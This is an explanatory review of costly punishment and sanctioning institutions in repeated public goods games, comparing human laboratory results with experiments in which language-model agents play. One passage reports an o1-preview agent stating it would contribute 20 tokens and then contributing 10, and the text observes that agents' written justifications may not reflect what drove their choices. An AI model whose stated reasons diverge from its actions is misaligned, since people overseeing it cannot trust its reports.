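# Punishment, reputation and voted penalties in repeated social dilemmas played by language-model agents

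## Costly punishment in repeated games: the theory and the human results

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Overfishing, tax evasion and shirking in a team are examples. One remedy is costly punishment, in which a participant gives up some of their own resources to reduce someone else's. Economists have studied it for decades in laboratory games that students play for small sums of money. More recently, researchers have had groups of agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the same games. The agents' behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how the incentives work and how people responded to them.

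### The public goods game

The usual laboratory version is the public goods game. Every player receives an endowment of tokens, puts some of it into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally, whoever paid in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, an experiment with language models, write the payoff of player i as

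πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + αC/N

where e is the endowment, cᵢ the player's own contribution, C the sum of all contributions, N the number of players and α the multiplier, which lies between 1 and N. Each token in the pot returns α/N to every player. Since α/N is below 1, whoever pays in a token loses on it personally. Since α is above 1, the group gains.

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player. If all contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44 and the other three earn 24 each. The free rider (a player who shares in the pot but contributes little or nothing) therefore gains 12 tokens by withholding 20, and each of the others loses 8.

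### How a language model plays it

In each round, the experimenter's software sends the model a prompt and reads the move from the model's answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on the choice between groups with and without sanctions. The prompts for the language-model agents contained the rules, the agent's own decisions and results from the previous five rounds, anonymised data about the other agents, and a request for a decision with a written justification. The researchers deliberately left out any hint of what the agent should aim for.

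Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used the four-player game above, with ten rounds and a punishment stage in some runs. He tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They too had a memory of five rounds. On each call, a model returned one structured action and could add a reason, which the software stored but never used.

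To produce an answer, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software samples one of them. A setting called temperature (0.7 in Bin Tareaf's standard runs) controls how much the answers vary. The same prompt can yield a contribution of 20 tokens once and 15 the next time, so such experiments need many runs.

The model itself does not change between rounds, so punishment can deter an agent or provoke revenge only through the text in its prompt. A person who lost 12 tokens in round 2 may still resent it in round 9, but for an agent with a five-round window, round 2 has dropped out of the prompt by round 8 and only its effects on later moves remain.

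### Deterrence, and who pays for it

Costly punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see one another's contributions and may buy punishment points. In many experiments each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, a punishment ratio of 3 to 1. In the example, the free rider gains 12 tokens, so three points leave a gain of 3, four cancel it, and five turn it into a loss of 3. A selfish player who expects more than four points does better by contributing, so if everyone believes the threat, no one has to spend tokens on punishment.

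But someone has to pay to make the threat of punishment believable. Suppose two of the three contributors split the five points, one spending 2 tokens and the other 3, and the free rider contributes 20 in the next round. Each contributor then earns 8 more than before. After subtracting what they spent on punishment, the first is 6 ahead and the second is 5 ahead, while the third, who spent nothing, is 8 ahead. Cooperating while leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that it gives the players a second dilemma on top of the first. If all three contributors wait for someone else to punish, nobody does, and the free rider keeps the 12 tokens.

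Punishment loses the group more than it loses the punisher. Each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target, so five punishment points destroy 20 tokens. A reformed free rider who contributes 20 tokens adds 12 to the group's total, because the 20 paid in become 32 paid out. The group therefore needs two rounds of such contributions to recover its loss, and it cannot recover the loss from punishment in the last round.

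### Why the horizon matters

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, use backward induction to predict what happens when players care only about their own money, know this about one another, and know that round 10 is the last. Punishing in round 10 costs money and cannot bring any later gain, so nobody punishes. Without the threat of punishment, nobody contributes in round 10 either. Since nothing that happens in round 9 can change round 10, the same reasoning applies to round 9 and to every round before it. The prediction is therefore zero contributions and zero punishment in every round, so the punishment stage makes no difference.

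An indefinite horizon takes away the starting point of that argument. Let the game continue after each round with probability δ. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ is 0.9. A contributor who pays for all five points alone can expect to recover 8 tokens in each of those rounds, provided the free rider stays reformed, and comes out ahead if δ exceeds 5/13, or about 0.38. (The bystander still does better.)

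Cooperation can survive without a punishment stage if δ is high enough. If all four players contribute until someone withholds and contribute nothing from then on, a player who withholds gains 12 once but loses 12 in every later round, earning 20 instead of 32. Withholding therefore brings no net gain when δ is at least one half. However, this threat harms the players who contributed as much as the one who withheld, whereas punishment points can be aimed at one person.

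Language models may not reason this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models cooperated more when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. Yet they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last, and their contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds, whereas human contributions fall. Teo thinks the models retrieve a level of cooperation associated with the type of game rather than compute one from the round they are in. That may apply only to this family, since Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models across 38 games in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. The effect of a known end point may therefore vary widely between models.

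### What punishment did among people

People do not play as backward induction predicts, with or without punishment. Fehr and Gächter review older experiments without punishment, in which players began by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their endowment. In the final round, 73 percent of 1,042 people contributed nothing. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, in which many people are willing to contribute if others do, but somewhat less than the others. These small shortfalls compound over rounds. For example, if a group starts with an average contribution of 10 tokens and everyone then gives nine tenths of the previous round's average, contributions fall to about 3.9 tokens by round ten.

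Fehr and Gächter's experiment, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000, had 112 students play in groups of four, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 as in the example. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without, and knew the length of each part as it began. Some groups stayed together. For the others, the software drew new groups every round from a pool of 24 people. It also shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that nobody could acquire a reputation or an image score, which is a public tally of how a player has treated others.

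Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth, and the punisher's total cost rose from 1 token for one point to 4 for three and 30 for ten. Later work instead used a 3 to 1 ratio of the target's loss to the punisher's cost. The free rider in the example earns 44 tokens, so one point removes 4.4 tokens and costs the punisher 1. Three points from the same punisher cost 4 tokens and remove 13.2, which is more than the free rider gained by free riding.

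Fixed groups contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the last round the averages were 3.2 and 18.2, and 82.5 percent of players in the punishment condition were contributing everything they had. Reshuffled groups averaged 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. When the punishment rounds came second, contributions jumped in the first of them, before anyone had received a punishment point, which is about as direct a sign of deterrence as this design can give.

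The punishment that did occur was well aimed. In fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, and players who were sanctioned after holding something back gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. Earnings took longer to recover. In round 1 they were about 40 percent lower with punishment than without. Fixed groups were earning more with punishment than without by round 4 and finished about 20 percent ahead, while reshuffled groups needed nine rounds and finished about 10 percent ahead.

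*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) tested whether people would pay to punish strangers. Participants played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and no two players met more than once, so punishers could not benefit if the free riders they punished contributed more later. Cooperation still flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Fehr and Gächter name negative emotions towards defectors as the immediate cause of the punishment. In the earlier paper, 33 people who did not take part in the experiment rated how angry they would be at someone who gave 2 tokens while the others gave 14 to 18, and the median rating was 6 on a 7-point scale. Anger addresses the weak point in the theory, because an angry player also punishes in the last round. It is an open question what, if anything, might play the same role in a language model.

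### Punishing the cooperators

Fehr and Gächter's result generalised less well across societies than one might have expected. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a single protocol with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The game was the one in the worked example, with fixed groups of four, 20 tokens, a return of 0.4, ten rounds, and up to ten punishment points per target at 3 to 1. They distinguished punishment of people who had contributed less than the punisher from punishment of people who had contributed as much or more, and called the second kind antisocial punishment.

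It turned up everywhere, but in very different amounts. How harshly people treated free riders varied only slightly between cities, whereas in some places players punished those who had matched or outdone them as hard as they punished free riders. The mean contributions over ten rounds, out of 20 tokens, show the consequence in six of the sixteen cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
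|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions at least weakly significantly in eleven cities and made no significant difference in five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90). Across groups, Herrmann and colleagues found that one more point of average punishment of free riders went with about half a token more in contributions, while one more point of antisocial punishment went with 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 less after allowing for differences between cities. These are correlations, but their direction fits the incentives, since someone who expects to be punished for contributing as well as for withholding has little reason to contribute.

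Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but they could guess that it was the high contributors, and people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was strong in seven cities and weak or absent in the others, so there must be other motives too. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so punishing anyone put the punisher two tokens further ahead of that person, which is reason enough for a player who cares about rank. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

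### Ten rounds against fifty

Punishment may leave everyone poorer even where it raises contributions. The economists Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that group earnings are often lower when players can punish one another, but tend to rise during an experiment as cooperation grows and less punishment is needed. The recovery can be slow. In the example, five points destroy 20 tokens. If the target then gives 4.6 tokens more per round (the average response in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups) instead of the full 20, the group gains only about 2.8 tokens a round and breaks even in the eighth round after the punishment. A ten-round experiment will often end before then.

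Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in 2008 by varying the length of the game. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that 207 people played in fixed groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to each member of the group. In some groups, players could also spend one token to remove three from another player. The players knew whether they would play ten rounds or fifty.

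Over ten rounds, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens and lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round. Over fifty rounds, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens, and earnings ended up about 3 tokens per round higher than without it. Even in the first ten rounds, players in the fifty-round game contributed more and punished less than players in the ten-round game. In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Bryner quotes Gächter's explanation that freeloaders come to know that punishers are around, so the threat is enough and punishment becomes rare.

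The benefit of punishment did not last through the final round. Yong reports a massive drop in average earnings in round fifty, when people took chances or punished with impunity. Engelmann and Nikiforakis stress that the result comes from fixed groups and a design that restricted players' punishment strategies. The benefits have been much less secure in human experiments that let players answer punishment with counter-punishment. The experiment shows that fifty rounds were enough to make punishment profitable under favourable rules, but not that length alone would be enough.

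### What to measure

The human results suggest three measurements for any experiment of this kind, whoever or whatever is playing.

Contributions are the first outcome to examine. They are most informative in the later rounds and when compared with contributions by the same players in a group without sanctions. This comparison matters more for language models than for people, because contributions in human groups reliably decline without punishment, while agents may not free ride at all. If agents contribute 20 tokens in every round with or without a punishment stage, there is no free riding to deter, so their contributions are not evidence of deterrence.

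Net payoff is what players earn minus the tokens they spend on punishing others and lose to being punished. At a 3-to-1 ratio, it equals πᵢ minus one token for each punishment point given and three for each point received. In the ten-round game of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, punishment would look successful if judged by contributions alone, but it lowered players' net payoffs by 4.7 tokens a round.

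The last measure to record is the share of punishment points that falls on players who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This is needed because the total number of points can be the same in a group that punishes its free riders and in one that punishes its best contributors.

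## Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided whether players could punish one another. A sanctioning group may make its members richer in the end, but it is expensive at first, and players who are free to choose their group can leave before the benefits arrive. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied this choice among people in 2006. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave a version of it to language models and concluded that reasoning models, which are trained to deliberate at length before they answer, are worse at cooperating than models that answer directly.

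### How people chose

In the 2006 experiment, 84 participants in seven populations of twelve played 30 rounds. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a full account. At the start of each round, every participant chose a group with or without sanctions, then played a public goods game with the others who had made the same choice. The endowment was 20 tokens and the multiplier was 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend theirs on one another, and each token spent either raised the recipient's earnings by one or lowered them by three.

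In round 1, only 36.9 percent of participants chose the sanctioning group, where average earnings were 38.1 tokens, compared with 44.4 in the sanction-free group. Free riders earned 30.2 tokens in the sanctioning group and 49.7 in the sanction-free group. But contributions in the sanction-free group soon collapsed, and from round 5 onwards high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the sanction-free group. By round 30, 92.9 percent of participants were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 tokens on average, while the few left in the sanction-free group contributed nothing.

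This started with the roughly 13 percent of participants who joined the sanctioning group in round 1, contributed at least 15 tokens and also punished. Newcomers then copied them. Four in five people raised their contribution when they moved to the sanctioning group, and 62.9 percent punished immediately after moving, although a selfish newcomer would have contributed and left the punishing to others. Punishing also became cheaper over time, because there were fewer free riders and more people to share the cost. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 percent of what high contributors who did not punish earned.

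Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Results from five laboratories met all the replication criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9 percent of people chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than people in the group without sanctions. The early reluctance to join the sanctioning group did not replicate, as more than half the participants in every laboratory chose it in round 1.

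### Rewards and punishments among people

Participants in the 2006 study assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. In Gürerk's regression, each punishment token a player received was associated with a contribution 0.44 tokens higher in the next round, while reward tokens were associated with a slight, statistically insignificant decrease.

A second experiment, with 168 people, tested punishment and reward separately. In some populations, people chose between a sanction-free group and a group that could only punish. In others, they chose between a sanction-free group and a group that could only reward, where each token spent gave the recipient three. In round 1, 76.4 percent of those offered the reward group chose it, compared with 31.2 percent of those offered the punishment group. Yet in round 30, the last, average contributions were 7.0 tokens in the reward groups and 20.0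 in the punishment groups. Contributions in the punishment groups did not fall at the end, although the participants knew how many rounds they would play. Of the 88 people in those groups in the last round, 87 contributed all 20 tokens and the other contributed 19.

Gürerk's explanation is that people mostly reward those who already contribute, and that rewards have to continue for as long as the good conduct does. A threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone complies. The share of the reward group's members who gave rewards fell from 78.5 percent in the first five rounds to 30.3 percent in the last five. Punishment, by contrast, went mainly to low contributors. People who contributed less than their group's average received 10.4 punishment tokens on average, and those who contributed more received 0.7.

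### The version for language models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran populations of seven agents, all on the same model, for 15 rounds. They kept the 20 tokens, the multiplier of 1.6, rewards at 1 to 1 and punishments at 1 to 3. In each round, an agent chose a group, then a contribution, and then, if it was in the sanctioning group, how to spend its 20 sanctioning tokens. In the sample records, members of the sanction-free group also received 20 extra tokens and kept them.

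The five-round record in each prompt included the agent's written justifications, the sanctions it had received and its rank among the players. The rank may have encouraged agents to compete, even though the researchers stated no goal. The anonymised data listed every player's group, contribution, sanctions and payoff under agent numbers that the software reshuffled each round.

An agent could see that "Agent 4" had contributed nothing this round and punish it. But because of the reshuffling, an agent could not tell what "Agent 4" had done in the previous round, or identify the agents that had punished it. Agents therefore could not build lasting reputations or take revenge on those who had punished them, so the experiment does not show whether they would start feuds if they had the chance.

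The published prompts gave agents the number of the current round but not of the last one, so agents could not reason backwards from a known final round. Cooperation did not collapse in the late rounds for some models, but this is not evidence that they would cooperate in a round they knew to be the last.

### What the rules imply

Each group's pot is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members, so the temptation to free ride depends on the group's size. In a group of n players, a player gets back 1.6/n tokens for each token they contribute.

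| Members in the group | Return on one's own token | Gain from withholding 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | −12.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 15.4 |

A lone member faces no dilemma. If it contributes all 20 of its tokens, they become 32, and the extra 20 bring its total to 52, the same as each agent earns when all seven cooperate fully. In the original design with human participants, a lone member made no decisions and received 40 tokens, according to Lo Iacono and colleagues. One agent running on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, worked out the 52 tokens in round 14. It also wrote that contributing everything would maximise its payoff "regardless of others' actions", which stops being true when a second member joins.

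When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, six punishment tokens are enough to cancel the gain from free riding, since they remove 18 from the free rider's payoff. The other six members can supply them by spending one token each. As in the four-player game, the group recovers its loss if the free rider then contributes fully for two rounds.

Rewards leave the group's total earnings unchanged, because the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. For rewards alone to make contributing worthwhile, the other members would have to give each contributor at least 15.4 tokens more than they give a free rider in every round. The agents' 20 sanctioning tokens each would be enough for this, but they would have to keep giving more than three quarters of those tokens to one another, and each agent would earn more by accepting rewards and giving none.

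### Results by model

The runs took place between January and March 2025. The four models that answered without extended deliberation were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models were OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the last at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the table, "free riders" is the share of decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer.

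| Players | Mean contribution | In sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 36.95 |
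| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.83 |
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | not given | not given |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more on average than every reasoning model, and none of them free rode. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people did the reverse.

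The row for people is not directly comparable with the rows for models. The 18.3 tokens are the average in the sanctioning group only (the other group averaged 2.9), and the 92.9 percent is the share in round 30. The figures for models cover all agents in both groups and all 15 rounds. The closest human figure comes from Gürerk's punishment-only experiment, in which whole populations averaged 14.5 tokens over 30 rounds and 10.9 over the first 15. Compared with that 15-round average, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated far more than people did, and o3-mini at medium effort cooperated about as much.

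GPT-4o-mini's agents spent about two fifths of the time in the sanction-free group, where nobody could punish them, yet none of them ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Their contributions therefore cannot have depended much on sanctions. The same may be true of the other cooperative models, which hardly ever left the sanctioning group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not run populations that had only a sanction-free group, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much the sanctions added to contributions.

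It is also unclear why Llama-3.3-70B joined the sanctioning group almost from the first move. Gürerk found that people who had read about the results of earlier sessions were less reluctant to join the punishment group and lost less to punishment once there. Language models' training data probably contains accounts of many such experiments, perhaps including this one, so the models may be more like those informed participants than like newcomers to the game.

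### Four trajectories

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how contributions moved over the 15 rounds.

The four non-reasoning models became more cooperative. One Llama agent contributed 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 20 in round 6. Its stated reasons for the increases were to raise the group's earnings and to test whether others would follow. Once everyone was contributing the full amount, it decided to reward all the others equally.

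Populations of o1-mini agents moved in the opposite direction, towards zero. One agent joined the sanctioning group in round 1 and contributed 10 tokens, but other members punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.7 tokens. In round 2 it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing. In rounds 3 and 6 it gave the loss as its reason for staying out of the sanctioning group.

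Heavily punished people could also leave, but the sanctioning group's growth and prosperity gave them a reason to return. In the o1-mini populations, the sanctioning group averaged only about two of the seven agents per round, so this agent, which punishment had driven out without reforming, had little to gain by returning.

At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its behavior. In one medium-effort run, every agent joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, for a payoff of 46 each. No agent broke this norm, so there was nothing to punish, but none tried to raise it either. The paper gives one agent's reasons, and each time the agent justified repeating its choice by noting that the previous rounds had been uniform. The design may have encouraged this, since each prompt repeated what the agent had written in the previous five rounds.

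The populations of o1-preview agents and of o3-mini agents at high effort swung between cooperation and defection. One o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in round 4 to get what it called a guaranteed 40 tokens. It later returned and contributed everything, and in round 9 it received 19 reward tokens and earned 66. In round 15 it wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens but contributed 10.

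### The reasons agents gave

GPT-4o sorted the written justifications into 15 categories, with more than one allowed per text. Economic reasons appeared in 94.5 percent of the justifications for choosing a group, for both the cooperative models and the defecting model, but the justifications differed on what would be profitable. Those from the cooperative models mentioned gaining control over the course of the game more often (68.5 against 30.1 percent). Those from the defecting model more often mentioned risk (36.7 against 5.8 percent) or a wish to avoid complexity (27.3 against 0.4 percent).

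The gap was wider for contributions. Fostering cooperation appeared as a reason in 91.5 percent of cases for the cooperative models and 28.1 percent for the defecting model. Deliberate free riding appeared in 0.1 percent of cases for the cooperative models and 28.3 percent for the defecting model. References to equilibrium play, the self-interested best response to what others are expected to do, appeared in 3.6 and 35.9 percent, respectively.

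Cooperative models mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment in 30.8 percent of their explanations of how they had used their sanctioning tokens. The agents' numbers were reshuffled in every round, so nobody could have retaliated against a particular agent. Either the explanations did not take this into account, or they referred to the risk of more punishment across the group.

These percentages describe what agents wrote, which may not be what produced their choices, as the o1-preview agent's last contribution shows. "The defecting model" is only o1-mini, so this part of the analysis compares four models with one, not non-reasoning models with reasoning models in general.

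### What the sanctions cost

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each population lost to sanctions. If agents contribute c tokens on average, they keep an average of 20 − c and receive 1.6c from the pot. With the extra 20 tokens, their mean payoff before sanctions is 40 + 0.6c. Rewards cancel out across the group, so any shortfall from this figure must come from punishment. The researchers do not report the estimates below, which cover only models that were almost always in the sanctioning group.

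| Model | Payoff before sanctions | Actual mean payoff | Estimated loss | Share of the gain from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 2.9 | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 46.8 | 4.4 | 39% |
| o3-mini, medium | 46.6 | 41.5 | 5.2 | 78% |

Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed the most, and GPT-4o's agents had the highest net payoff. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 tokens less per round than Llama's but earned more because they hardly punished.

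Each punishment token destroys four tokens, so Llama's loss corresponds to only about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. If the ratio of 0.06 compares tokens with tokens, each agent also gave out around 18 reward tokens a round, nearly everything it had. Those rewards would have brought the group no net gain, since they only moved tokens from one agent to another.

The losses were probably uneven. A Llama agent remarked in round 13 that nobody had yet used sanctions, at least in the five rounds it could see, and the o3-mini agents who all contributed 10 tokens lost nothing. The punishment must have been concentrated in other runs or other rounds. (For o3-mini at medium effort, the published cumulative payoff works out at 42.9 tokens a round instead of 41.5, which would lower the estimate to 3.7.)

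Populations running on o3-mini at high effort earned 36.95 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. People in the sanctioning group also earned less than 40 in round 1, but their earnings recovered within a few rounds. The main results do not show how much of the agents' punishment fell on high contributors, so it is unclear whether these models punished too harshly or punished the wrong agents.

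### Does reasoning undermine cooperation?

The data support a narrower claim than the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests. The study ran most models five times. The seven agents in a run influence one another, so five runs give five independent observations, not 35. The study ran o1-preview, which cost about 55 dollars a run, and o3-mini at high effort only once each. These are two of the five reasoning configurations, and the only two that the researchers call unstable.

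All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in how OpenAI trained them. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, did cooperate, which is slight evidence that the cause isn't common to all of OpenAI's models, but it differs from the o1 models in more than reasoning.

The cleanest available comparison is between o3-mini's low, medium and high effort settings. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, when it should have fallen if deliberation itself eroded cooperation. The share of free riders showed no clear trend, at 7.2, 0 and 29.5 percent. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so the rise in contributions is also weak evidence, but neither measure supports the general claim.

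The researchers' robustness checks covered Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run for each change.

| Change to the game | Llama-3.3-70B: mean contribution | o1-mini: mean contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (original runs) | 18.71 | 5.39 |
| Multiplier 1.2 | 18.73 | 3.95 |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 18.80 | 1.43 |
| Punishment removes 1 token, not 3 | 18.80 | 6.14 |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens, not 1 | 18.47 | 3.33 |

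The contrast between the two models persisted under every change, including different endowments and a prompt that described the game as a community project. The community-project prompt did reduce o1-mini's free riding from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, so the wording may matter somewhat. The checks show that these two models differ reliably, but with only one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, they cannot show that reasoning causes the difference.

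Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed the same amount whether a punishment token removed three tokens or one, and almost the same when punishing cost three times as much. If fear of punishment had kept them contributing, weaker or more expensive punishment should have made some difference. The model apparently contributes a lot in this game whatever the sanctions are.

### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from 2026 test the claim about reasoning on later models, but neither is a replication because neither lets agents choose between groups or pay to punish. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. One was the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than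 if both defect. Cooperation rates in that game ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning capability, size or generation did. Reasoning made little difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for its "Thinking" version. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but it rose over successive generations of Google's.

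Knowing which round was last also affected cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 percent until round 9 of 10 and then dropped to zero, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round 10. Populations running on these two models might behave similarly under Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts, which did not specify the last round, but quite differently if the agents knew when the game would end.

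In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had a mean cooperation score of 91.2 with partners who played generously and 17.7 with partners who played to extort an advantage. Non-reasoning models showed the same pattern, but the partner's strategy affected them less.

This suggests another reading of the 2025 results, in which reasoning makes a model more responsive to what the others do rather than less cooperative in general. Seven such agents could settle on full contributions or on none, depending on how the first rounds go. The o1-mini agent that left after heavy punishment in round 1, and then ended up among agents that contributed nothing, could have been responding to the others or selfish from the start. Placing a single o1-mini agent among six Llama agents that contribute almost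 everything could help distinguish these explanations. A selfish agent would exploit the others unless they punished it, whereas a conditional cooperator would contribute too.

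## A punishment stage added to the public goods game

When agents can choose their own group, it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation comes from the sanctions. Having a model play the same game with and without a punishment stage tests this more directly. Bin Tareaf and Teo both did this in 2026, with open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, and found that punishment mostly lowered contributions or left them unchanged. That would be unusual for people. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 7,100 participants and found that punishment consistently raised contributions, although its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

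### Twelve small models

Bin Tareaf's agents played the four-player game for ten rounds. In the version with punishment, each agent could spend up to 10 tokens on each of the others, at the usual ratio of 3 to 1.

Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens. He mentions no model in which they rose. Three models are missing from the comparison. One, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, completed only one run of the public goods game. The other two are probably Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, whose agents never bought punishment and contributed the same amount with and without the option. His statistical procedure leaves out comparisons in which nothing varies.

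Most of the other models punished heavily. The median model bought punishment in 97 percent of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. At that rate, a group of four destroys 40 tokens a round. Full cooperation earns the group only 48 tokens a round more than no contributions at all, so this much punishment would wipe out most of the gain even if everyone cooperated fully.

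Punishment did not help partly because many of these models contributed heavily without it. The table converts Bin Tareaf's figures for the game without punishment into tokens. The last column shows the most that punishment could have added in round 10.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Room for an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
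| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.4 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 10.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Phi3-mini | 10.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.0 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| People (published averages) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions were low enough to rise by that much. Four models were already contributing within a token of the maximum, so punishment had almost no free riding to deter.

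This ceiling explains why contributions did not rise, but not why they fell. It also does not apply to Qwen3-32B, whose agents contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and so had room to contribute more.

### What the comparison across models adds

Adding the punishment stage caused the falls, since each model played both versions under otherwise identical rules. But the stage adds text to the agents' prompts as well as penalties, and the text alone might matter. Bin Tareaf found that presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percent of the endowment, or 4.2 tokens. A control version in which agents assign points that have no effect would help separate the influence of the text from that of the penalties.

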